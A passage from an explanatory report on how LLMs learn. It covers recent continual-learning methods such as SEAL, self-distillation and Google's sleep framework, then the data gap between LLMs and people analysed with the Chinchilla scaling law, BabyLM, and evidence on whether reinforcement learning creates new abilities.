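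To test this on continual learning, Behrouz and colleagues converted two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. They assigned different update speeds to the models' layers and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to sort short texts into categories that were added over time. The three datasets covered 150 kinds of customer request, 77 kinds of banking query and 70 Wikipedia topics. The researchers compared these Hope models with elastic weight consolidation, a method that uses a separate external learner, and Llama models that had the same extra training but could learn only from context. Hope was the most accurate on all three datasets.

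Sorting short texts is much simpler than maintaining a billing system, though, and Hope was weaker than a transformer at some things. In one test, models had to find a particular item among several similar ones in a 16,000-token text. An ordinary transformer scored 61.4, a version of Hope that kept attention scored 60.8, and the full version of Hope, which replaces attention, scored 14.8. Changing the weights therefore seems to work better as an addition to the context window than as a substitute for attention.

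Experts on continual learning were not very impressed. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that the idea wasn't new and that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Goodhart also said the results don't resolve forgetting. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author, how far the work had come towards continual learning, he said it might be enough but he doubted it.

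### Training material the model writes itself

Lampinen and colleagues got better results from fine-tuning when they added conclusions that the model had worked out from the facts. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method developed at MIT that trains a model to write more useful material of this kind. The model reads a passage and lists its implications. A training program fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on the list, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. RL rewards the model for writing the lists that led to the best scores.

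The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset. The model learned either from one passage at a time or from 200 passages together. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly without access to the passages.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
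| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's notes, before RL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's notes, after RL (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped the model. Its own notes helped a good deal, and after two rounds of RL they were slightly better than notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because the original model could already understand these passages when they were in its context window. Even with SEAL, the model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly from memory, so the shipping company would do better to keep the manual in the context window.

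A model updated with SEAL also forgets. When the researchers updated it on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. They had not built in any protection against forgetting. Training is slow, because judging each set of notes means fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. The method also needs questions with known answers for every passage.

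SEAL is better known for a result on visual puzzles from ARC, an earlier test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. The researchers used only eight test puzzles, which they selected because the model could solve them with the right training settings. After RL, the model proposed five ways to train itself on each puzzle's examples, and 72.5 percent of these 40 proposals led to a correct answer. Before RL, 20 percent of its proposals did, while settings designed by people succeeded every time. A 2026 opinion column in Mint overstated this result, reporting that a model with a billion weights went from solving none of the ARC puzzles to solving over 70 percent of them.

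### Learning from its own answers

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model reproduce answers that someone else wrote, often in a style quite unlike its own. This can move the weights further than the new skill requires. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, avoid the problem by having the model learn from answers it writes itself. They use the same model in two roles, as follows:

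1. The student sees only a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the question and an expert's answer to it, and assigns a probability to every token the student might have written at each point.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

For a question x, an expert's answer c and a student's answer y, training reduces the average of

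log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, c)

where the first π is the probability that the student gives to the answer and the second is the teacher's. The average is zero when seeing the expert's answer makes no difference, which means that the student has absorbed what the example had to teach. In practice, the researchers got the best results from a variant that swaps the two roles in the formula.

The researchers tested this on a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. When asked to choose the right software tool for a request, the model solved 42 percent of the problems by itself and 100 percent when it could see an expert's answer. The model with access to the answer served as the teacher. The researchers read 50 of its chains of reasoning and found them all valid, so it didn't seem to be simply copying. The teacher also stayed close to the original model, with probabilities that differed from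 the original's by 0.68 on the researchers' scale, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers then taught one model three skills in a row: answering chemistry questions, choosing tools and reasoning about medical cases. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model got worse at each skill once training on the next one began, but with self-distillation it learned all three and kept them, along with unrelated abilities it had before. This is close to what the shipping company needs, and some of the best evidence that a single LLM can add skills without obvious damage to its existing ones.

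However, self-distillation depends on in-context learning. If a model can't use a worked example, the teacher does no better than the student, and the student has nothing to learn from it. The poor scores on CL-bench are therefore relevant to self-distillation too, as is Byrnes's textbook on a wildly unfamiliar science. The method can make permanent what a model can already learn from its context window, but it can't easily go beyond that.

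Later work suggests that self-distillation eases the trade-off between stability and plasticity without removing it. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original method treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete solution at every token, and calls this a "maximum-plasticity choice". It proposes limiting how much of the teacher's information the student takes on. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning when there is only one task. Its analysis of self-distillation still includes a term that trades accuracy on the current task against retention of earlier ones.

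### Weight changes generated in one pass

SEAL and self-distillation both require a training run whenever the LLM has something new to learn. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, instead trains a second network to read a document and directly output a LoRA adapter for the LLM. Training this second network takes a lot of compute, but it happens in advance. The shipping company could then turn a new customs notice into weight changes almost at once.

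*Internalizer* (2026) applies the same approach to a version of DeepSeek V4 with 284 billion weights, twenty times more than any model previously used for this. It handles documents of up to 4,096 tokens, or several pages. In the test, the LLM predicted each token of a new document from the correct text before it. It got 84.9 percent right with the generated adapter, about 22 percentage points more than without it.

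The score without the adapter was already above 60 percent, because much of any text is predictable. The test also measures recitation, and a model may recite a fact without being able to use it, as with the reversal curse. The researchers present the network as a basis for further work and next plan to measure whether it helps on real tasks. The LLM's own weights stay frozen, so nothing in them is lost. But a shipping company with a thousand documents would have many adapters and need some way to choose or combine them.

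### Google's sleep phase

In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* announced a method that combines several of these ideas. The method starts from Hope's fast and slow blocks. While the model is awake, it takes in text and its fast blocks change. At set intervals, it stops taking in text and sleeps in two stages. In the consolidation stage, before a fast block overwrites what it has learned, the model adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block. It trains only these weights, so that after the update it behaves as it did before. Then it clears the temporary weights from the fast block. In the dreaming stage, the model writes its own practice material and trains on it, much as SEAL does.

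Behrouz and colleagues report that the best version of their Sleep method answered 48.9 percent of SQuAD questions correctly after learning from one passage and 46.2 percent after learning from 200. SEAL scored 46.7 and 43.2 percent. Without dreaming, Sleep scored between 35 and 37 percent, not far above the untrained model's 31.9 percent, so most of the gain on this test came from the self-written practice material. Sleep also beat SEAL on the eight ARC puzzles, by 80 percent to 72.5, but eight puzzles are too few to establish much.

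Consolidation also improved skills other than recalling facts. It raised an 8-billion-weight Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 73.8 to 79.2 percent. Another form of self-distillation reached 76.6 percent.

The most relevant test of forgetting used two languages that the models had not seen in pretraining, Manchu and Kalamang. A model that learned them only from context did much worse when it had to learn one after the other, and mostly returned to its earlier behavior. Ordinary fine-tuning caused so much forgetting that it did worse than learning from context on at least one of the languages. Hope with three stages of consolidation translated nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Its scores rose with each additional stage, which supports the two-speed account.

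Two languages are still a short sequence to learn. The method also needs either more weights after each sleep or a reserve of unused ones to switch on gradually. The paper attributes forgetting to limited capacity, and extra weights do provide room for new knowledge. But the pricing model forgot even though its two weights were enough for both tasks, so how a model uses its capacity matters too. A model that slept every night for years would eventually need to merge or discard some of its stored knowledge.

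### What these experiments leave untested

A programmer at the shipping company might learn the booking system in her first month, use that knowledge to understand the billing module in her third, and redesign both by the end of the year. Each step depends on the last, so if she misunderstood bookings, her redesign would fail. The experiments on LLMs have mostly used separate facts, or skills that don't depend on one another, so they can't show whether knowledge stored in this way is reliable enough to build on. Byrnes reserves the term continual learning for open-ended learning roughly like the programmer's.

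Nearly all the models were small by current standards, with 8 billion weights or fewer. *Internalizer* used a much larger one but tested it only on predicting text. These results don't show whether the largest models would forget less because they have more capacity, or forget more, as some of the evidence suggests. The sequences were also much too short to reveal the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found.

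People also chose the passages, divided them into tasks and decided when training should happen. Liu told Transformer that a system that learned as people do would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Some researchers are starting to work on parts of this. For example, Zemel's team has built a memory system that follows instructions about what to remember and what to ignore, according to Young.

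### Do any released models learn from use?

The leading LLMs apparently don't keep learning after release. Google's October 2026 announcement described deployed LLMs as "largely static", and the column in Mint treated models that keep changing their weights as something AI companies had not yet released. Social media recommendation systems do adjust continuously to what people watch and click, but they are a different kind of system.

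The closest language models come to continual learning is periodic retraining on data from their users. Datawizz (2026), a company that sells tools for specialised language models, announced a product that does this in January. If a customer support worker edits a reply that the model suggested, the software records the edit as a preference to train on. It counts a reopened case as a failure. The software then fine-tunes the model and tests the new version before releasing it. Datawizz describes the process as "configurable, not always-on", and the claims about how well it works come from the company itself. The shipping company could use such a service to get a somewhat better assistant every few weeks, but the assistant's weights still wouldn't change during a conversation.

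Developers have reasons besides forgetting to be careful about models that keep learning. Goodhart notes that businesses trust a model partly because if it worked yesterday, it will work today, whereas one that kept learning could start behaving differently for each customer. Malicious users could teach it to be racist. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, warned at Davos in January 2026 that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid once the model changes. The absence of such models may partly reflect caution, and doesn't prove that nobody can build them.

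### The dispute over how hard the problem is

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that it would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast later that year. Amodei disagreed in August 2025, saying Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. All four statements appear in Transformer.

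Some of the disagreement is about what needs solving. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks continued scaling, without a special method, will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Amodei's suggestion about longer context windows is similar. Patel has in mind learning that is closer to how an employee improves over months on the job. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is somewhere in between. He expects a major change to the algorithms behind LLMs, but thinks the field may need only three to five more big papers to reach a solution.

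Google announced its sleep phase about two months before Douglas's forecast was due. His wording allows two readings of "solved". If it means that a leading LLM learns from use by changing its weights and keeps its old skills, the forecast had not come true by then. Google's researchers were still presenting this as an unsolved problem, with results from small models. If good notes and long context windows count as a satisfying solution, Douglas has a better case, since an assistant with a good harness can already carry corrections from one week to the next. Patel's prediction also remains open, but it fits the first year of results better than Douglas's does. Researchers have found several ways to make LLMs forget less, but they have not yet shown an LLM getting steadily better at a job over months by changing its weights.

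## How much more data does an LLM need than a person, and can scale close the gap?

Even an LLM that never forgot anything might learn a new job slowly, because LLMs seem to need far more examples than people do. Researchers call this a difference in sample efficiency, or how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Larger LLMs learn more from each piece of text. If this trend continued until they needed as little data as a person, the difference would be one of degree.

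### Counting the words

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that comes to 210 million words, close to his figure of 200 million tokens by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading LLMs at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

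That description fits only the upper end of his range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Reaching a million times would take 200 trillion. Companies often keep these totals secret, but Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 (75,000 times the person's total), and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen 3 (180,000 times). The difference is still enormous, but "a hundred thousand fold" would be a safer summary.

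Patel makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's previous 16 years of experience, he writes, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. This comparison is looser than the one for text, because a self-driving car's network has to run on a computer in the car, which limits the network's size, and smaller networks need more data to reach the same accuracy. The companies may also want a better driver than the average teenager.

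### What an infinitely large model would save

Patel considers the objection that LLMs are too small. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and he guesses that leading LLMs have roughly 5 trillion weights. If a synapse is equivalent to about one weight, an LLM 20 times larger might learn as efficiently as a person.

He answers with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of its training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with what people now call the Chinchilla law, after a model in the same paper:

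L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average −log p that pretraining reduces. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a writer's next word can't always be predicted. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B scale these two terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

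Patel gives only the result of his calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct:

1. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to divide it between a larger network and more data, because training takes about 6ND operations. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Researchers call a model with this balance compute-optimal.
2. The network term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
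3. With unlimited weights, the network term falls to zero. The data term can then grow to fill the whole amount without changing the loss, so a smaller dataset D′ is enough, where B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
4. Rearranging this gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

Hoffmann and colleagues reported α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, even an infinitely large network could reduce the data needed to match a compute-optimal one by a factor of at most about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. If the original gap is 50,000-fold to 500,000-fold, a gap of about 6,000-fold to 60,000-fold would remain.

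Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the program used to fit the constants had stopped too early. Their corrected constants give a factor of 7.1.

The Chinchilla model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its limited size adds 0.081 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.075. An infinitely large network would have no loss from limited size, so it could match Chinchilla's total loss with a data term of about 0.157, which takes 190 billion tokens. That is still more than 900 times what Patel thinks a person gets. A network 20 times larger than a compute-optimal one, the advantage Patel estimates for the brain, would cut the data needed only about fourfold.

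The saving is much larger for small models trained on more data than is compute-optimal. Developers often train models this way because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the corrected constants give a saving of about 170 times. But this saving mostly makes up for the model's small size, and the infinite network would still need about 90 billion tokens, or 450 times a person's total.

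### Does the result depend on the formula?

The Chinchilla law adds the two terms together, which assumes that the benefit of extra data doesn't depend on the size of the network. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that it does. The law's errors were largest when a large network had little data or a small one had a lot. Patel's thought experiment is an extreme case of a large network with little data, so this finding could have undermined his argument.

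Videau and colleagues propose raising the sum to a power k, so that L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E. The best balance between weights and data keeps the same form, and two models still have the same loss when their sums in brackets are equal, so the formula for the saving is unchanged, although the fitted exponents differ. The table applies this formula to several sets of results, including Farseer, a published collection of training runs.

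| Fit | α | β | Maximum cut in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Chinchilla law, Farseer runs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Videau and colleagues' law, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues' law, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

The exact number is uncertain, but Patel is right that different constants don't change the nature of the result. All of these fits rule out cutting the data needed by a factor of thousands.

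### What the formula can't tell us

The calculation holds the loss constant, and people would do badly on that measure. A reader commenting on Dwarkesh Patel's site pointed out that humans don't come close to LLMs at predicting the next token. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suggests in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that even GPT-2 was better at it than people are. Someone who has heard 200 million words therefore predicts text worse than the LLM trained on trillions, but has learned to do other things, some of which LLMs still do poorly. The scaling law doesn't show how much data an LLM would need to learn those things.

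Another reader argued that abilities may not improve steadily as loss falls. A slightly lower loss might push a model past a threshold where it becomes much better at learning from its context window or from RL. Something like this has happened before: GPT-2 was bad at learning from context, and later models are much better. But the argument gives no reason to expect the next threshold at any particular size.

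This use of the formula also extrapolates far beyond the experiments it was fitted to. With unlimited weights and 200 million tokens, the corrected constants predict a loss of 3.7, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. A language model with a loss of 3.7 would be very poor. But the smallest dataset Hoffmann and colleagues used was 25 times larger than 200 million tokens, and their largest network was thousands of times smaller than the brain.

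Finally, the Chinchilla runs mostly used each piece of text once. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examined how well a model can be trained on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. It combined repeated passes over the data, larger networks, ensembles (groups of models whose predictions are averaged) and stronger regularization, which discourages a network from memorising its training data. With 200 million tokens, Patel's estimate for a person, the best combination worked as well as having 5.17 times as much data. That figure is an estimate that assumes unlimited network size and an unlimited number of models in the ensemble, but a single model an eighth of an ensemble's size kept 83 percent of the ensemble's benefit.

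So repetition helps, but again only by a single-digit factor. A new learning algorithm could do better, because α and β describe only one way of training. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for approaches that increase these values. Patel thinks people are already "on a different scaling curve altogether", which would make the difference qualitative.

### Evolution as a head start

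Some people object that counting only the words a person meets in one lifetime is unfair, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain. They suggest that an LLM's trillions of tokens may just make up for its lack of that evolutionary history.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold what an LLM learns in pretraining. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, and the weights of a leading LLM at terabytes. The genome actually holds only about 750 megabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters and each is one of four, which takes two bits to store. That is too little space for evolution to have stored trillions of separate connection strengths.

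Evolution could still have passed on something very useful. The program that trains an LLM is tiny compared with the weights it produces, and a few inherited rules, such as a tendency to watch faces or to expect objects to stay where they are, might greatly reduce the experience a child needs. Patel accepts this, but he thinks the learning itself happens within a lifetime, using good settings and loss functions that evolution found. Loss functions define what the brain learns to do better, and Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that they were the more important discovery.

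Gwern doubts that evolution found an especially good design. He writes that none of the many proposed learning rules that real neurons could follow works better than backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a network's weights. He also notes that the human brain looks increasingly like a scaled-up primate brain, and that some birds are remarkably intelligent with much smaller brains. These comparisons count against a uniquely human way of learning, but primates and birds might share a better one than LLMs have.

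Evolution may therefore explain why people learn from so little data, but this doesn't show that LLMs can do the same. If evolution gave people a better learning algorithm, training larger LLMs on more text with the current algorithm wouldn't provide it.

### Senses, exploration and replay

Children also learn from sights, sounds and other sensations, which Patel estimates would raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. An LLM trains on 10 to 100 trillion tokens, so including sensory data reduces the gap to a factor of 100 to 10,000.

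He doubts that this extra data explains human intelligence, because blind and deaf people lack much of it and are just as intelligent. He says deaf people who communicate through signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. Gwern adds that most sensory data is redundant. Someone looking at a screen in a room receives a huge number of bits, but very few of them are new. Most estimates of an image's useful content come to only a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and small models can learn to handle images well.

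This evidence shows that no single sense is essential, but not that a child could do without all of them, since a blind child still hears, touches and moves, and a deaf child still sees. So the language-only ratio probably exaggerates the gap, but it would be wrong to dismiss the gap by counting every bit that reaches the eye as data.

Children also choose what to learn, and in theory a learner that seeks out the most informative examples can need far fewer of them. Gwern isn't convinced that children seek out such examples, since they may watch the same video hundreds of times and seem to explore a new game largely at random. He also writes that training on data from robots, which act on the world as children do, has not greatly improved models at other tasks.

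The brain's replay of old experiences is another possible explanation. Replay adds no new information, but it lets a person learn more from an event by revisiting it many times. Developers can do the same by repeating training data, as *Pre-training under infinite compute* did, but the fivefold gain there suggests that plain repetition isn't enough. A person may do something more useful, such as imagining how an event could have gone differently, which would be a difference in the learning algorithm.

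### The data needed for one more skill

The teenager in the driving comparison already understands roads, objects and other people, while the network may have started with random weights. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed how much people rely on such prior knowledge. They changed the graphics of a simple computer game so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders, keys and monsters. Players finished the original game in less than two minutes but took more than 20 to finish the most heavily disguised version.

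A fairer comparison would be between the amounts of data an educated adult and a pretrained LLM need to learn one more skill. Evolution and childhood then matter much less, because both learners start with a great deal of knowledge. Patel thinks LLMs still do badly here. He writes that a programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new language, whereas AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Companies that supply this data advertise, for example, for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. Models also practise more, since in RL they may attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student may try a textbook problem once or twice.

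This is Patel's best argument, though his evidence for it is indirect. Spending on data shows how much companies use, which may be more than they need. They also want one model to handle every kind of document for millions of customers, which is more than they would ask of a new employee.

The shipping company's assistant can learn a new booking command from one sentence in its context window, about as efficiently as a person. But the low scores on CL-bench suggest that it has trouble with harder material, and Ghosh and colleagues needed hundreds of examples to teach models an invented grammar reliably by fine-tuning. Pretrained models therefore seem to learn efficiently only when the new skill is a variation on what they already know.

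Some of this inefficiency is probably avoidable. On mathematical text, the methods in *Pre-training under infinite compute* were 17.5 times more data-efficient than simply continuing to pretrain the model. A gain of that size matters more for learning one more skill than for pretraining, because the LLM may then need hundreds or thousands of times more data than a person, rather than hundreds of thousands. Nobody seems to have measured that gap carefully for a range of skills.

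### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM challenge tests how much a language model can learn from roughly the number of words a child hears. It began in 2023, and entrants look for more efficient ways to train models and for clues about how children learn (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). The main contests allow 100 million or 10 million words. Models may go over the text up to ten times, and there is no limit on computing power (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth challenge, which adds a contest in English, Dutch and Chinese.

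Training method seems to matter a lot at this scale. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word contest learned by filling in words hidden throughout a text instead of predicting the next word. The training program changed which words it hid as the model improved. Other strong entries combined this method with next-word prediction.

Making the text more childlike has been less successful. Only 39 percent of the original BabyLM data was language a child would plausibly encounter, and the rest came from other high-quality sources. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that training on speech addressed to children doesn't consistently help models learn grammar in English, French or German. So children probably don't learn efficiently because of the simple way parents talk to them.

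Gwern counts BabyLM among several cases in which networks seem to learn from small datasets about as well as people or animals do. This is a reason to doubt that the gap is a hundred thousand fold for everything. But BabyLM mostly tests things like grammar, simple facts about the world and keeping track of objects in a story. A model could do very well on these without knowing nearly as much as a teenager, let alone being able to maintain the shipping company's billing system.

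Using BabyLM models to explain how children learn is also a problem, because with so little text, a model's behaviour depends mostly on its built-in biases, such as its architecture and starting weights (*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026)). If a BabyLM model learned grammar as fast as a child, it would show that this much text can be enough for some learner, but not that the child's brain has the same biases.

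### Gwern's proposal for much larger networks

Gwern thinks larger models may close the gap if they are also trained very differently. He argues that today's LLMs settle too quickly on solutions that rely on memorising their data, which work well on common examples but fail on unusual ones. He suggests that people remember much less of what they read because the brain has found more general rules instead.

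His idea draws on an effect called grokking. When researchers train a small network on a simple arithmetic problem, it may memorise all the training examples and still fail on new ones. If they keep training it long enough, it sometimes starts solving those too, because it has switched from memorised answers to a general method.

Gwern proposes trying to produce this switch in an LLM. Developers would train a network with more than 10 trillion weights, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words of very varied, carefully filtered text. They would repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate. The high rates would push the network out of solutions based on memorisation (he calls this "catapulting"), and the low rates would let it refine whatever it found next. He expects such a model to look bad for most of its training, and to improve in sudden spurts as children do.

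This doesn't contradict the Chinchilla calculation, which assumes ordinary training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* gives the idea a little support, since its fivefold gain also came from large networks, strong regularization and repeated data. However, the paper found steady improvement rather than the sudden switch Gwern hopes for.

The proposal is untested. Gwern writes that there is almost no research on LLMs with more than 10 trillion weights, or on using this learning-rate schedule with large ones. He suggests testing it first on arithmetic, by setting aside the hardest 0.1 percent of problems and checking whether catapulted models improve faster on them with scale, even if they do worse on average. He calls the idea speculative, and the page for *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists his confidence in it as "unlikely". If it did work, size would be necessary but not sufficient,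 because developers would also have had to change the learning algorithm.

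## Does reinforcement learning give LLMs skills that were not in their human data?

In pretraining, an LLM learns from existing text, nearly all of it written by people. In RL, it learns from the results of its own attempts, so Byrnes's argument about the limits of imitation doesn't directly apply. In principle, the model could find methods that no person has ever written down. Researchers disagree about whether this happens or whether RL mostly makes an LLM better at using what it learned from human text.

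### Rewarding the attempts that beat the average

RL with verifiable rewards needs tasks that a program can mark, for example by measuring what share of software tests a piece of code passes, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains. Suppose a developer asks an LLM to write a function that turns a booking into an invoice, and has a set of tests for it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, works as follows:

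1. The model attempts the task several times. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated.
2. A program runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average, using Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s. Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the average reward, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Researchers call Aᵢ the attempt's advantage.
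4. The training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in the others less probable.

If the model makes eight attempts and two pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failing one gets −0.58. Training pushes the model strongly towards the two successes and more gently away from the six failures. Every token in a successful attempt gets the same advantage, including tokens in mistakes that the model later corrected. After many updates, the model might pass six times out of eight.

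If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, however close one attempt came. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from the tasks it most needs to learn from. If a model would succeed once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight has only a 0.8 percent chance of containing a success. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives this as a reason AI companies buy so many worked examples from experts. RL can make the right solution more likely only if the model already has some chance of producing it.

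### How AlphaZero managed without human examples

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without training on human games. It began with the rules and a network with random weights, and played against itself. The network estimated which moves looked promising and which side would win. Before each move, the program used these estimates to search possible continuations, and the search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then brought the network's guesses closer to the moves the search had picked and to the games' final results, which made the next search better. AlphaZero later beat Stockfish, the chess engine that grandmasters train against, as Transformer recounts.

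Board games suit this method unusually well. Their rules are exact, so a program can work out what any move leads to. Every finished game has a definite result, and each game takes so little computation that AlphaZero could play millions.

Self-play also avoids the problem of the eight failures. When two equally bad copies of a program play Go, one of them still wins, so even very poor play provides some information about which moves are better. As the program improves, so does its opponent. An LLM attempting a hard proof has no such opponent, so failing doesn't give it information about which steps were better.

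LLM training is more like that of AlphaGo, the earlier DeepMind program that beat Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players, then improved by playing against itself. Its success shows that a system can start from human data and still surpass people, at least in a game.

### Was the ability already there?

If RL creates new abilities, an RL-trained LLM should solve problems that its base model, the version before RL, can't solve in any reasonable number of attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that gets a problem right 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

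To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The invoice task had two successes in eight attempts, so its pass@1 is 0.25 and its pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare open models before and after RL. The models had 7 billion to 32 billion weights, and the tasks covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt at each task, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the models without RL caught up and usually overtook them.

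In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved.

| Training with RL | Practice problems, 1 attempt | Practice problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
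| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) nearly tripled a model's single-attempt accuracy on new problems, but the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell. After training step 150, the model improved much more on the problems it practiced on than on new ones. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 when it had many attempts, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

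A model given hundreds of attempts might sometimes guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 problems they checked, at least one solution was valid. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

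Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models more reliable at things they could already do, but had narrowed the range of solutions they tried. Fine-tuning a small model on worked solutions from a stronger one did increase the number of problems it could solve, so the small models were capable of learning more than they had learned through RL.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reached a similar but milder conclusion. A small Qwen model got 29 GSM8K problems right only after RL, but the base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. Short RL training mostly taught the models to lay out their answers properly, while longer training also modestly improved their reasoning.

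### A few decisions in each answer

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) examined where the improvement came from in a newer model, a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3. RL had raised its single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers had the base model write the answers, but when the two models' top choices for the next token differed, they used the RL-trained model's choice. This affected about 4 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4 percent, which recovered about nine-tenths of the gain from RL. Making the base model start with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2 percent by itself.

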